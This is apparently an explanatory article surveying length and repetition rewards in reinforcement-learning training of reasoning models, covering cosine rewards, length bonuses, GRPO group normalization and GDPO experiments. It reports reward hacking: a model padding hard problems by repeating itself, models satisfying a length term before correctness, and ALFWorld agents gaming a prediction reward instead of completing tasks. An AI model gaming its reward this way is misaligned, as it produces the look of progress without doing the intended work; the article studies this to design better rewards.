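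For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the cosine reward and a repetition penalty raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.9% on MATH-500 and from 24.4% to 26.9% on the 2024 AIME. The plain-reward run from the same starting point collapsed, and the researchers didn't report its scores. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, calls reward shaping "essential" for stabilizing growth in length. These experiments don't show that it is essential, because they don't include a plain-reward run with the loss averaging corrected.

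Yeo and colleagues also compared three other settings, all with the −10 at the limit and the repetition penalty:

| Setting | Right answer, from zero length to the limit | Wrong answer, from zero length to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 rising to 10 | 0 throughout |
| Reward B | 6 falling to 5 | −10 rising to 0 |
| Reward C | 10 falling to 9 | −10 rising to 0 |

Under Reward A, response length grew explosively. Padding raises the expected reward whatever the chance of being right, because a right answer earns twice as much just below the length limit as at half the limit. Benchmark performance got somewhat worse because the model became less able to finish within the limit. Neither the −10 penalty nor the repetition penalty prevented this.

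The researchers also found that responses became longer when right answers earned less relative to wrong ones. They describe this as learned risk aversion, in which the model must be more confident before answering is worthwhile. At half the limit, the expected reward is positive only if p exceeds 77% in the main setting, 48% under Reward B and 34% under Reward C. The gain from padding alone, however, is the same in all three, as is its threshold of 10/11. Higher rewards for right answers also increase the loss when a right answer hits the limit instead of finishing just short of it, from 11 points in the main setting to 15 under Reward B and 19 under Reward C. That may be why the higher rewards kept responses shorter.

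Yeo and colleagues also varied the context window while keeping the number of training samples the same. An 8,000-token window gave better results than a 4,000-token one, but a 16,000-token window did worse than 8,000. They concluded that a model may need more training to use a longer window. The reward may also have contributed, because the cosine curve stretches with the length limit, so a response must be longer to earn the same reward. A wrong answer of 3,000 tokens earns about −5.2 with a response limit of 6,144 tokens, as in the 8,000-token window, and about −9.0 with a limit of 14,336, as in the 16,000-token window.

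### Repetition as reward hacking

With enough training, the Llama model began to lengthen its responses to hard problems by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted. The formula predicts the most padding on hard problems, since the gain is largest when p is near 0. Consistent with this, Yeo and colleagues observed that when accuracy was low during training, the cosine reward pushed length up more and repetition increased.

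The model also wrote "alternatively," less often as training went on. The word's frequency is a rough measure of how often the model tried a different approach, so the drop suggests that the longer responses explored less. One keyword is weak evidence, though, because a model can change its approach without using it.

The researchers added a penalty for repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. If any sequence of 40 tokens has already appeared in the response, every token in the repeated copy receives −0.05. A 100-token passage copied word for word therefore receives −5 in total. A copied sentence of 30 tokens is not penalized, and neither is a passage that the model repeats in different words.

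PPO can assign a reward to an individual token, so it can apply the penalty where the repetition occurs. The discount factor, γ, determines how much of the penalty reaches earlier tokens, because a reward k tokens later is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 1, every token before a repeated passage receives the full penalty, including any sound reasoning at the start, and a 2,000-token loop incurs a total penalty of 100 points. With γ = 0.99, a token 100 places before the repetition receives 37% of the penalty, and one 500 places before it receives less than 1%.

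The reward for the final answer, by contrast, needs to reach early steps, because a solution may depend on one of them. With γ = 0.99, a step 1,000 tokens before the end would receive less than 0.01% of that reward. Yeo and colleagues therefore modified PPO to use separate discount factors for the cosine reward and the repetition penalty. The table gives the Llama model's accuracy with different combinations of these factors. TheoremQA tests the use of theorems from mathematics, science, engineering and finance.

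| Cosine reward γ | Repetition penalty γ | MATH-500 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4% | 20.6% | 32.4% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 25.7% | 34.5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 26.0% | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 19.5% | 30.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 18.5% | 32.0% | 1.7% |
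| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 15.6% | 25.5% | 0.2% |

The best results on three of the four benchmarks came from leaving the cosine reward undiscounted and setting the repetition discount to 0.999. Discounting the cosine reward did far more harm than any choice of repetition discount. Even with the cosine reward's discount set to 0.999, the model scored below its starting point on every benchmark except MATH-500.

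As the cosine reward's discount factor fell, the model wrote "alternatively" more often and abandoned approaches that didn't lead quickly to an answer. Accuracy was lower here when the model changed approach more often, which is another reason not to treat the keyword count as a measure of good reasoning.

In a direct comparison, adding the repetition penalty to the cosine reward improved benchmark performance and shortened responses, so some of the length that the cosine reward had encouraged was unnecessary. However, the penalty discourages only padding by repetition, and the incentive to pad in other ways remains.

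### Bonuses that pay for every extra token

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried a simpler bonus. It added L / L_max to a correctness term of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Every right answer still scored higher than every wrong one, but each extra token raised the reward. Responses grew more than with any other method in the study. Fewer of them finished within the length limit, and accuracy fell.

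The study aimed for longer responses because a plain correctness reward may teach a model to write shorter ones. Correct responses tend to be shorter. On one set of MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,295 tokens when right and 14,442 when wrong. A model trained on such examples could learn to associate short responses with reward, although much of the gap may exist because harder problems lead to both longer responses and more errors.

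The researchers tested four other ways to lengthen responses. Two restricted the training data, either to problems whose right answers were longer on average than the wrong ones, or to pairs with a long right answer and a shorter wrong one. The third left unfinished responses out of training, which removes the implicit penalty for reaching the length limit. The fourth rewarded words such as "wait" and "verify", up to 20 per response. All four increased length, but only rewarding words did so without clearly hurting accuracy. The cap may have helped, since padding a response with more than 20 of these words earned no further reward.

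*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a length bonus made responses substantially longer while benchmark accuracy stayed roughly flat. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that answers questions about images, to judge positions and distances. They added the bonus because ordinary reinforcement learning had produced short, formulaic reasoning. Longer reasoning may not have helped much on this task, since training without the bonus had already raised accuracy from 55.6% to 66.0% with short responses.

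*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewards length only on questions where it seems to help. It compares the accuracy of shorter and longer reasoning on each question. If longer reasoning is more accurate, the reward adds L / L_max to a correctness term of 1 or 0. If shorter reasoning is more accurate, the reward subtracts the same amount, and if there is no difference, it ignores length. The paper describes correctness as the principal term and length as secondary, but the length term can change the reward by nearly one point, about as much as a correct answer does. On a question that favours length, padding still raises the reward for every response, even when the extra tokens do nothing to improve the answer.

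### Bonuses with an upper bound

Other designs stop rewarding extra length once a response is long enough. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. Only right answers could earn a bonus, which was 0.2 if the response was between 320 and 512 tokens long. Padding a shorter right answer to 320 tokens therefore increased its reward, but padding it further earned nothing more, and going past 512 tokens lost the bonus.

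Accuracy rose with length in this case. With the bonus, responses grew and then levelled off. In an otherwise similar run without it, responses became shorter and average performance across six video benchmarks was lower. Feng and colleagues suggest that the bonus kept the model from abandoning detailed reasoning. Their experiment doesn't test whether the content of the extra tokens mattered, or whether another range would have worked as well. *VidGuard-R1* (2025), which trains a model to detect AI-generated videos, uses the same range with a bonus of 0.1.

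According to *LenGuard-GPC* (2026), a method for training models on spatial reasoning, a flat bonus above a minimum length can make responses cluster at the shortest length that earns it, with underdeveloped reasoning. The method instead raises the bonus in stages and then holds it constant. The bonus is meant to offset another part of the reward, which sums a penalty over all tokens and so tends to punish long responses even when their reasoning is valid.

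Wang and colleagues give the most detailed evidence that a length bonus can raise accuracy. They argue that a model rarely samples the long responses it needs to try several approaches. If the chance of stopping is at least ε at every token, the chance of producing a response of exactly L tokens is below (1 − ε)^(L−1). With ε = 0.001, that is less than 0.7% for 5,000 tokens. The argument is weaker than this figure suggests, because a model can learn to make stopping extremely unlikely until it has an answer, and with a tiny ε the bound allows very long responses.

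Their reward encourages length only when the answer is wrong. Each problem has a target length, which is the initial model's response length plus a fixed increase. A wrong answer loses 0.3/9,000 of a point for every token it falls short of the target. Correct answers lose nothing for being short, and exceeding the target brings no further gain. A separate penalty applies if any ten-token sequence appears more than ten times.

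The incentive to pad is much weaker here than in the cosine reward. The table shows how much padding alone adds to the expected reward of an answer with a 50% chance of being right. The last column gives the improvement in accuracy that would add the same amount without padding. For *Video-R1*, the calculation leaves out the rewards for format and for using the order of the video frames.

| Reward | Padding | Gain in expected reward | Equivalent gain in accuracy |
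|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, main setting | From half the limit to just below it | 2.25 | 35 points |
| Cosine, Reward A | From half the limit to just below it | 2.50 | 50 points |
| L / L_max for every answer, correctness term 1 or −1 | From half the limit to just below it | 0.50 | 25 points |
| *Video-R1* | From 319 to 320 tokens | 0.10 | 10 points |
| Wang and colleagues | From 500 tokens below the target to the target | 0.008 | Less than 1 point |

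These are differences in reward before any group normalization. The last two rows also involve much less padding, but this is by design, since more padding would earn nothing.

With GSPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the combined length and repetition terms raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.4% to 53.8%. The average on three broader tests rose from 66.1% to 67.6% in the paper's results table, though its text gives a larger gain. In mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 7.6 points and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.5. A second stage of training with a limit of 12,000 tokens raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average to 56.3%. With ordinary GRPO, the mathematics average rose by 3.3 points, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 18.7% to 16.4%.

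Other changes in the responses suggest more than padding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted reasoning behaviours in the responses, and instances of backtracking rose from 103 to 121. It also mapped the reasoning in 40 AIME samples as branching graphs, whose average depth rose from 13.8 to 14.75 and average width from 2.15 to 2.30. These changes are modest, the sample is small, and the results depend on how reliably one model can label another's reasoning.

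The length term alone also improved accuracy, but responses became extremely long and the share of distinct text dropped sharply. The repetition penalty alone kept the text varied but left responses short. Accuracy was highest and most stable with both. Runs with a modified version of GRPO averaged 52.7% when a sequence was allowed to appear ten times, and 51.5% when the limit was six or fifteen. Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit of six penalized normal mathematical repetition, such as restating a variable, while the limit of fifteen allowed padding.

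The results also depended on how much extra length the reward required. Targets 100 or 500 tokens above the initial length gave stable growth in both length and accuracy. When the researchers asked for 8,000 extra tokens at once, the model fell into repetition loops and its reasoning deteriorated. A direct reward for variety, based on the number of distinct ten-token sequences, led the model to write random characters and irrelevant mathematical symbols, and accuracy fell sharply.

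## Why training satisfies the length term before the correctness term

A model can usually learn to write shorter or longer responses sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems. When a reward includes terms for both length and correctness, the length term therefore tends to approach its maximum first, and accuracy may fall in the meantime. It is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from this competition, because limiting length also removes reasoning that some problems need.

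### Why length is easier to learn

Every rollout has a length, so a length term can score it even if the answer is wrong. But if a model solves a problem only 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing a right answer. Without one, the rewards in the group differ only because of length.

Length terms with a threshold miss many differences in length between responses, because they score all responses over the threshold alike. In *DLER*, an NVIDIA study of length limits, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that nearly half the groups earned no reward at the start of training, mainly because all 16 rollouts exceeded 4,000 tokens. The length term can't distinguish between the rollouts in such a group either. But a model can learn to stop sooner on easier problems, where some rollouts already fit within the limit, and the habit probably carries over to harder ones.

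The model also controls length directly. A response gets shorter as soon as the model becomes more likely to finish or less likely to start another check, and neither change requires new knowledge. *DLER* links longer reasoning to transitional words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 461 reasoning steps and 207 transitional words per response. After training with a length limit, it averaged 118 steps and 51 transitional words. The average step shrank only from 34 tokens to 29, so most of the reduction came from taking fewer steps.

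A model may get a problem wrong because, for example, it hasn't learned a theorem or can't reliably carry out a long calculation. Changing when it stops won't fix either. A new technique also helps only on the problems where it applies, whereas stopping sooner raises the length score on nearly all of them.

### NVIDIA's experiment with two equal rewards

The most detailed evidence comes from a later study by the same NVIDIA group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on 40,000 competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 1 for any response of at most 4,000 tokens, so a short wrong answer earned as much as a correct answer that ran over the limit.

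Two of the models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training took 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. The generation limit was 8,000 tokens, so a response could exceed the 4,000-token target and still finish.

The researchers tracked the length and correctness rewards separately while training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The length score nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered but began to fall again after about 400 steps. At that point, the longest response in each batch grew sharply, even though the average length score stayed almost perfect.

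GDPO, the method the paper is named after, normalizes the length and correctness rewards separately. Training with GDPO also satisfied the length term first, with the same early dip in correctness, but correctness then kept improving. The choice of method affected how well the model recovered but not which reward it learned first.

The next table compares each model before and after training with GRPO. "Over" is the percentage of responses longer than 4,000 tokens. The tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens and used 16 responses per problem.

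| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B over | 7B accuracy | 7B over | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.8 → 23.1 | 91.5 → 10.8 | 55.4 → 50.2 | 85.6 → 2.1 | 63.7 → 54.6 | 71.3 → 2.5 |
| MATH | 84.3 → 83.6 | 35.0 → 1.5 | 93.6 → 94.1 | 26.0 → 0.5 | 94.6 → 93.9 | 11.3 → 0.8 |
| AMC | 62.0 → 64.5 | 67.5 → 3.2 | 82.9 → 83.8 | 57.2 → 0.6 | 84.5 → 85.2 | 33.9 → 0.7 |
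| Minerva | 38.4 → 43.5 | 51.4 → 1.7 | 49.8 → 53.2 | 41.8 → 0.2 | 50.7 → 52.4 | 9.1 → 0.3 |
| Olympiad | 44.1 → 44.3 | 70.1 → 2.6 | 58.2 → 60.2 | 60.6 → 1.1 | 65.7 → 66.8 | 41.3 → 1.6 |

All three models lost between 5 and 9 points on the AIME. MATH scores changed by less than a point, and scores on the other three benchmarks rose. Models that often exceeded the limit before training did not always lose accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had exceeded it on 70% of its Olympiad responses and still maintained its accuracy there.

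The drops in AIME scores equal roughly two or three of the exam's 30 problems. Scores fell for all three models, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the paper reports no repeated training runs for these mathematics experiments, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

### Why a smaller weight changed so little

An obvious remedy is to make the length term count for less. The researchers kept the correctness weight at 1 and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model with smaller length weights. The results with GRPO were:

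| Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | MATH accuracy | MATH over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 94.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 94.0% | 0.5% |

Halving the length term's weight barely changed the share of responses over the limit. At a weight of 0.25, that share roughly doubled on the AIME, but 95% of responses still fit within the limit, compared with 14% before training. AIME accuracy rose by about a point with each reduction, so the weight may have had some effect, although the total gain of 3.1 points is only about one problem. The corresponding GDPO runs also showed the clearest increase in responses over the limit at 0.25.

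*GDPO* concludes that a model often maximizes the easier reward whatever its weight, unless the difference in weights is large enough to offset the difference in difficulty. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an answer has probability a of being right if the response runs over the limit and probability b if it stays within it. With a length weight of w, the expected reward is

- over the limit: a
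- within the limit: b + w

Staying within the limit gives a higher expected reward whenever a − b, the accuracy lost by staying short, is less than the weight w. With a weight of 1, no loss of accuracy is large enough to favor the longer response. At 0.75, the longer response is favored only if staying short would lower the chance of a right answer by more than 75 percentage points, and at 0.5 by more than 50. Few problems are likely to be that sensitive to length. At 0.25, the threshold drops to 25 points, which more of the hard AIME problems might reach.

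This fits the pattern in the table but is only an approximation. GRPO trains on normalized rewards, which can make the length term count for more than its weight suggests. Also, because generation stopped at 8,000 tokens, a response that needed 12,000 tokens to reach the right answer received no correctness reward during training, however heavily correctness was weighted.

How quickly the model can learn to satisfy each term also matters. Suppose that a few updates early in training could either bring another 40% of responses within the length limit or raise accuracy by 2 percentage points. With equal weights, the first change adds 0.40 to the average reward and the second adds 0.02. With a length weight of 0.25, the first still adds 0.10, five times as much as the second. The two gains would be equal at a length weight of 0.05.

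When a reward weights length against correctness, a large enough gain in the length term can always offset some loss of correctness. To prevent this and give correctness priority, the developer has to change which responses can earn the length reward, for example by giving it only when the answer is right.

A second experiment also found little response to fixed weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B on problems from MATH-500 with separate rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The table shows three of their GRPO runs. Each figure is an average over the run's best checkpoints, those that no other checkpoint matched or beat on all three goals.

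| Accuracy weight | Conciseness weight | Accuracy | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 tokens |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 83.0% | 861 tokens |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 tokens |

Doubling the accuracy weight from 0.25 to 0.50 barely changed accuracy, and the run with the highest conciseness weight didn't produce the shortest responses. The models were already solving most of these problems in under 900 tokens, so accuracy and conciseness may not have conflicted much.

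Lu and colleagues also adjusted each goal's weight during training, based on how strongly that goal was still changing the model and whether progress on it helped the other goals. The conciseness weight quickly fell from one third to about 0.2, while the accuracy weight kept growing. They attribute this to conciseness improving rapidly while accuracy needs continued learning.

### How much of the loss comes from the limit itself

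Before training, between 71% and 92% of AIME responses in the NVIDIA experiment exceeded 4,000 tokens. Some of those responses must have used the extra tokens to reach a right answer. A model that learns to stay within the limit could therefore lose accuracy even if the length term never drew training away from correctness.

By the same figures, the models became much better at solving problems within the length limit. Before training, 14.4% of the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME responses were within the limit, so at most 14.4% could have been both short enough and correct. After training, 50.2% were correct and 2.1% were too long, so at least 48.1% were both short enough and correct. By the same reasoning, Qwen3-4B went from at most 28.7% to at least 52.1%. Accuracy fell only relative to the original model's accuracy without the limit.

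Determining whether the 4,000-token limit or the length reward lowered AIME accuracy would require another run with the same limit but no separate reward for short answers. A hard cut-off like ThinkPrune's would work, since a short wrong answer gets no reward. If accuracy still fell by the same amount, the limit would be the likely cause, whereas if it held, the length reward would be.

*DLER* comes close to making this comparison. It used a hard cut-off at 4,000 tokens on the same two DeepSeek models, with the same training problems, number of rollouts and learning rate. AIME accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4% for the smaller model and from 55.4% to 55.6% for the larger one. Average response length on the exam fell from 16,916 to 3,551 tokens for the smaller model and from 13,241 to 3,230 for the larger one. A limit of 4,000 tokens therefore didn't have to reduce accuracy for these two models.

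But the successful runs also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. In an earlier run in the same study, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO and the hard cut-off, and its AIME accuracy kept falling as responses got shorter. Switching to the batch's standard deviation recovered about 3 points at roughly the same length. The full recipe recovered the rest by also changing the clipping rule and discarding groups in which every rollout had the same reward. GRPO can therefore lose accuracy under a length limit even without a separate length term.

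The normalization also mattered with two separate rewards. With the reward unchanged, GDPO reduced the AIME losses from 6.7, 5.2 and 9.1 points to 0.4, 2.3 and 6.8. At least part of GRPO's loss was therefore avoidable, but these experiments can't show how much came from the separate length reward and how much from the normalization. A clean test would train each model four times, once for each combination of reward and normalization, with the same clipping rule, sampling method and generation limit.

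The limit itself may explain more of the loss in stronger models. Qwen3-4B started with the highest AIME accuracy and lost the most, even with GDPO. *DLER* didn't test Qwen3-4B, but it did apply its recipe to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a similarly strong model, with a looser limit of 6,000 tokens and no separate length reward. AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers blame the public training problems, which they think are too easy for such a model, but a loss caused by the limit would look the same.

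### Other experiments that track rewards separately

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, recorded both rewards while training the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a tighter limit. The length reward was 1 up to 1,024 tokens and fell to 0 at 2,048. The table gives each method's average rewards after training, over three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Reduced length weight" is the researchers' own method, which lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum.

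| Training | Correctness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GRPO | 0.296 | 0.973 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| Reduced length weight | 0.533 | 0.923 |

With GRPO, the model nearly maximized the length reward but ended with lower correctness than it started with. The GRPO reward also included a format reward and a penalty for diverging from the original model, so this isn't a clean comparison with the other methods. In the GDPO runs, which provide better evidence about the order of learning, correctness improved substantially only after the length reward neared its maximum.

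Reducing the length weight as the length reward approached its maximum raised correctness by a further 8.5 points. One would expect this gain if a nearly satisfied length term had been holding correctness back. As in the NVIDIA experiment, however, extra reasoning could account for some of the gain, since the model's average response to benchmark problems also grew from 487 to 856 tokens.

Shorter reasoning is not always less accurate. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) reports that models identifying aircraft, cars, flowers and pets became less accurate when the reward required longer reasoning. On such a task, learning to be brief first may do no harm. Zhu, Su and Liu still warn that a format reward can reach its maximum early and dilute the accuracy reward.

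Training does not always satisfy the simpler-looking reward first. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call software tools, using GRPO with equal reward weights. The correctness reward levelled off by about step 25 to 30, while the format reward was still near zero.

The scoring probably helps explain this order. Correctness ranged from −3 to 3, with partial credit for choosing the right tool or naming the right parameters, whereas format earned 1 or 0. Correctly formatted responses were also rare at first. When *GDPO* tested one of the same base models on tool calling, the model used the correct format only 4.7% of the time. At that rate, 82% of groups of four rollouts would contain no correctly formatted response to learn from. The length reward was much easier for the mathematics models to earn at first. Before training, 8.5% of the smallest model's AIME responses and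 65% of its MATH responses were within 4,000 tokens, so many groups of 16 would have included responses that earned it.

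## How group normalization enlarges a small length term

A developer sets the length term's weight to control how much length counts in the reward. But GRPO trains on advantages, and dividing by the group's standard deviation to compute them can cancel that weight. A length term far too small to make a wrong answer score higher than a right one can then affect an update as strongly as correctness does.

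### The same penalty in two groups

Take the uniform linear penalty again, w × length / 8,000, with w below 1 so that every right answer earns more than every wrong one. Suppose the model samples four rollouts and all four are wrong:

| Tokens | Reward, w = 0.3 | Advantage | Reward, w = 0.003 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.0375 | +1.34 | −0.000375 | +1.34 |
| 2,000 | −0.0750 | +0.45 | −0.000750 | +0.45 |
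| 3,000 | −0.1125 | −0.45 | −0.001125 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | −0.1500 | −1.34 | −0.001500 | −1.34 |

The smaller weight makes the differences between rewards 100 times smaller. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.00042, so dividing by it leaves the advantages unchanged. Four right answers of these lengths would also get these advantages, because GRPO removes the extra point for each right answer when it subtracts the mean.

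Now suppose the two longest answers are right:

| Tokens | Answer | Reward, w = 0.3 | Advantage, w = 0.3 | Advantage, w = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | wrong | −0.04 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| 2,000 | wrong | −0.08 | −1.04 | −1.00 |
| 3,000 | right | 0.89 | +1.04 | +1.00 |
| 4,000 | right | 0.85 | +0.96 | +1.00 |

Length has little effect on advantages in this mixed group because most of the standard deviation, about 0.46, comes from the gap between right and wrong answers. With w = 0.3, an extra 1,000 tokens lower a right answer's advantage by 0.08, compared with 0.89 in the all-wrong group. With w = 0.003, they lower it by less than 0.001, so reducing the weight in a mixed group reduces the effect of length, as a developer would expect.

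When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the absolute size of the length differences cancels out too. Four wrong answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens would also get advantages from +1.34 to −1.34. The Kimi formula removes absolute differences by design, and group normalization has the same effect on every linear penalty in these groups.

The weight also cancels for a length term with a threshold. If one of four wrong answers fits within a length limit and the other three don't, the one that fits gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values that one right answer and three wrong ones would get. This may partly explain why reducing the length weight had so little effect in NVIDIA's *GDPO* experiment.

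### When the weight cancels

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* derives the advantage for any additive length term. With c for the correctness term, ℓ for the length term and w for the weight, it is

A_i = [(c_i − mean c) + w × (ℓ_i − mean ℓ)] / √(σ_c² + w²σ_ℓ² + 2wσ_cℓ)

Here σ_c and σ_ℓ are the standard deviations of the two terms within the group, and σ_cℓ is their covariance, which is positive if right answers tend to have higher length scores. In a uniform group, every part of the formula that involves c is 0. The weight then cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving (ℓ_i − mean ℓ) / σ_ℓ.

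In a mixed group with a small weight w, the denominator is mostly σ_c, so the influence of length is roughly proportional to w / σ_c. If a share p of the answers is right, σ_c is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half are right and 0.24 when only one in 16 is. Length therefore counts about twice as much in the second group, so its influence grows even before a group becomes uniform.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, considers groups in which every attempt fails and the reward includes a small extra term. The term's weight cancels completely if the spread of the weighted term is much larger than both the spread of any other varying part of the reward and ε, a tiny constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

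The second condition is easy to meet because ε defaults to 0.000001 in the software Wang used. For the four wrong answers above, w would have to fall to about 0.000007 before ε halved the advantages. The first condition fails more often. If one of the four rollouts missed a format reward, that difference would determine most of the standard deviation, as correctness does in a mixed group, and the length weight would again affect the size of the advantages.

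Two other papers reach the same result in different settings. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) considers training without reference answers, where a rollout earns its main reward by agreeing with the majority of its group. The weight on any extra reward approximately cancels when every rollout agrees, but generally not when some disagree.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the cancellation in *APR* for groups in which every answer is right. Their penalty applies only to the text a model writes after it first reaches its final answer, and most of that text is repeated checking.

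The weight can still make a difference over a whole training run. Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with penalties of 0.0002 and 0.0005 per redundant token. With the smaller penalty, accuracy improved by 4.0% more and length fell by 4.4% less. Responses initially had about 1,400 redundant tokens on average, so the two settings deducted about 0.28 and 0.7 from the reward for a right answer. Penalties this large matter in mixed groups, where the weight doesn't cancel.

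*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compared weights much further apart. It trained a model with Arora and Zanette's standardized penalty at weights of 0.01 and 0.2, and tested it after 800 steps:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a length term | 87.2% | 5,788 | 41.0% | 12,885 |
| Weight 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,349 | 41.4% | 9,544 |
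| Weight 0.2 | 60.5% | 1,265 | 41.3% | 10,412 |

A weight 20 times as large made MATH-500 responses only 6% shorter. One would expect this if the model was solving many of its training problems on every attempt, since the weight cancels in groups where every response is correct. But the larger weight also lowered MATH-500 accuracy by another 15.5 points, so the cancellation doesn't fully explain the results.

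### How large the enlarged term can get

With the standard deviation used in the tables above, group normalization limits every advantage in a group of G rollouts to at most √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four rollouts and 3.87 for 16. A length term in a uniform group can therefore be as strong as, but no stronger than, the correctness term in a mixed group.

For two wrong answers of different lengths, the formula in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* gives both advantages a size of exactly 1, however small the difference in length. The paper nevertheless concludes that the advantages grow without limit as that difference shrinks. In fact, the change in advantage per token grows without limit. If one answer is 1,000 tokens longer than the other, each extra token accounts for a thousandth of the gap between their advantages, whereas if it is one token longer, that token accounts for the whole gap.

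Wang's experiments show what an enlarged term can do, although the term rewarded predictions rather than length. Wang trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. The agents earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a small reward based on how well they predicted their next observation.

Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached about ±7 to ±9 at all three weights. By the end of training, the agents completed no more than 1% of their tasks, compared with 49.5% for agents trained without the reward. They had learned to stay where they could predict everything. When Wang kept the reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the success rate was 51.6%.

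The advantages were so large because Wang's software normalized each step of each attempt as a separate value. Four attempts of up to 50 steps give up to 200 values, which allows advantages of about 14. A length term usually enters the reward once per rollout, so it can't reach that size.

The same algebra applies to a length term, but Wang's collapses occurred with a prediction reward, so they are only an analogy for length. Two of Wang's controls suggest that enlargement alone does not ruin training. Agents trained without the prediction reward still received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which passed through the same normalization, and none of them collapsed. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random values that the agent couldn't influence, success fell to 23.4% but not to zero. The worst damage came from a term that the agent could raise without doing the task. A length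 penalty has the same weakness, because a model can always reduce the penalty by giving up sooner.

### How often groups are uniform

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G rollouts are all correct is p^G, and the chance that they are all wrong is (1 − p)^G. The table lists the sum of the two, which is the same for p and 1 − p, so each row covers both an easy problem and a correspondingly hard one.

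| Accuracy on the problem | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 70% or 30% | 25% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 90% or 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% or 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% or 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups help most on problems of medium difficulty and do little for problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. In Wang's runs, which kept the total number of attempts constant, agents trained with groups of 4, 8 and 16 all collapsed, and those trained with groups of 16 collapsed slightly earlier than those trained with groups of 4.

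A model's average accuracy doesn't determine the share of uniform groups. If the model solves each problem half the time, almost no groups of 16 are uniform. If it solves half the problems 99% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, its average accuracy is still 50%, but 85% of the groups are uniform.

In the *DLER* experiments, nearly half the groups earned no reward at first, but later in training close to 40% consisted entirely of right answers within the limit. Liu and colleagues say these easy groups pulled responses down to about 2,000 tokens when the limit was 4,000. But under a hard cut-off, all the rewards in such a group are equal and every advantage is 0, so these groups can't have shortened responses directly. With a graded length penalty, they would have shortened responses directly and at full strength.

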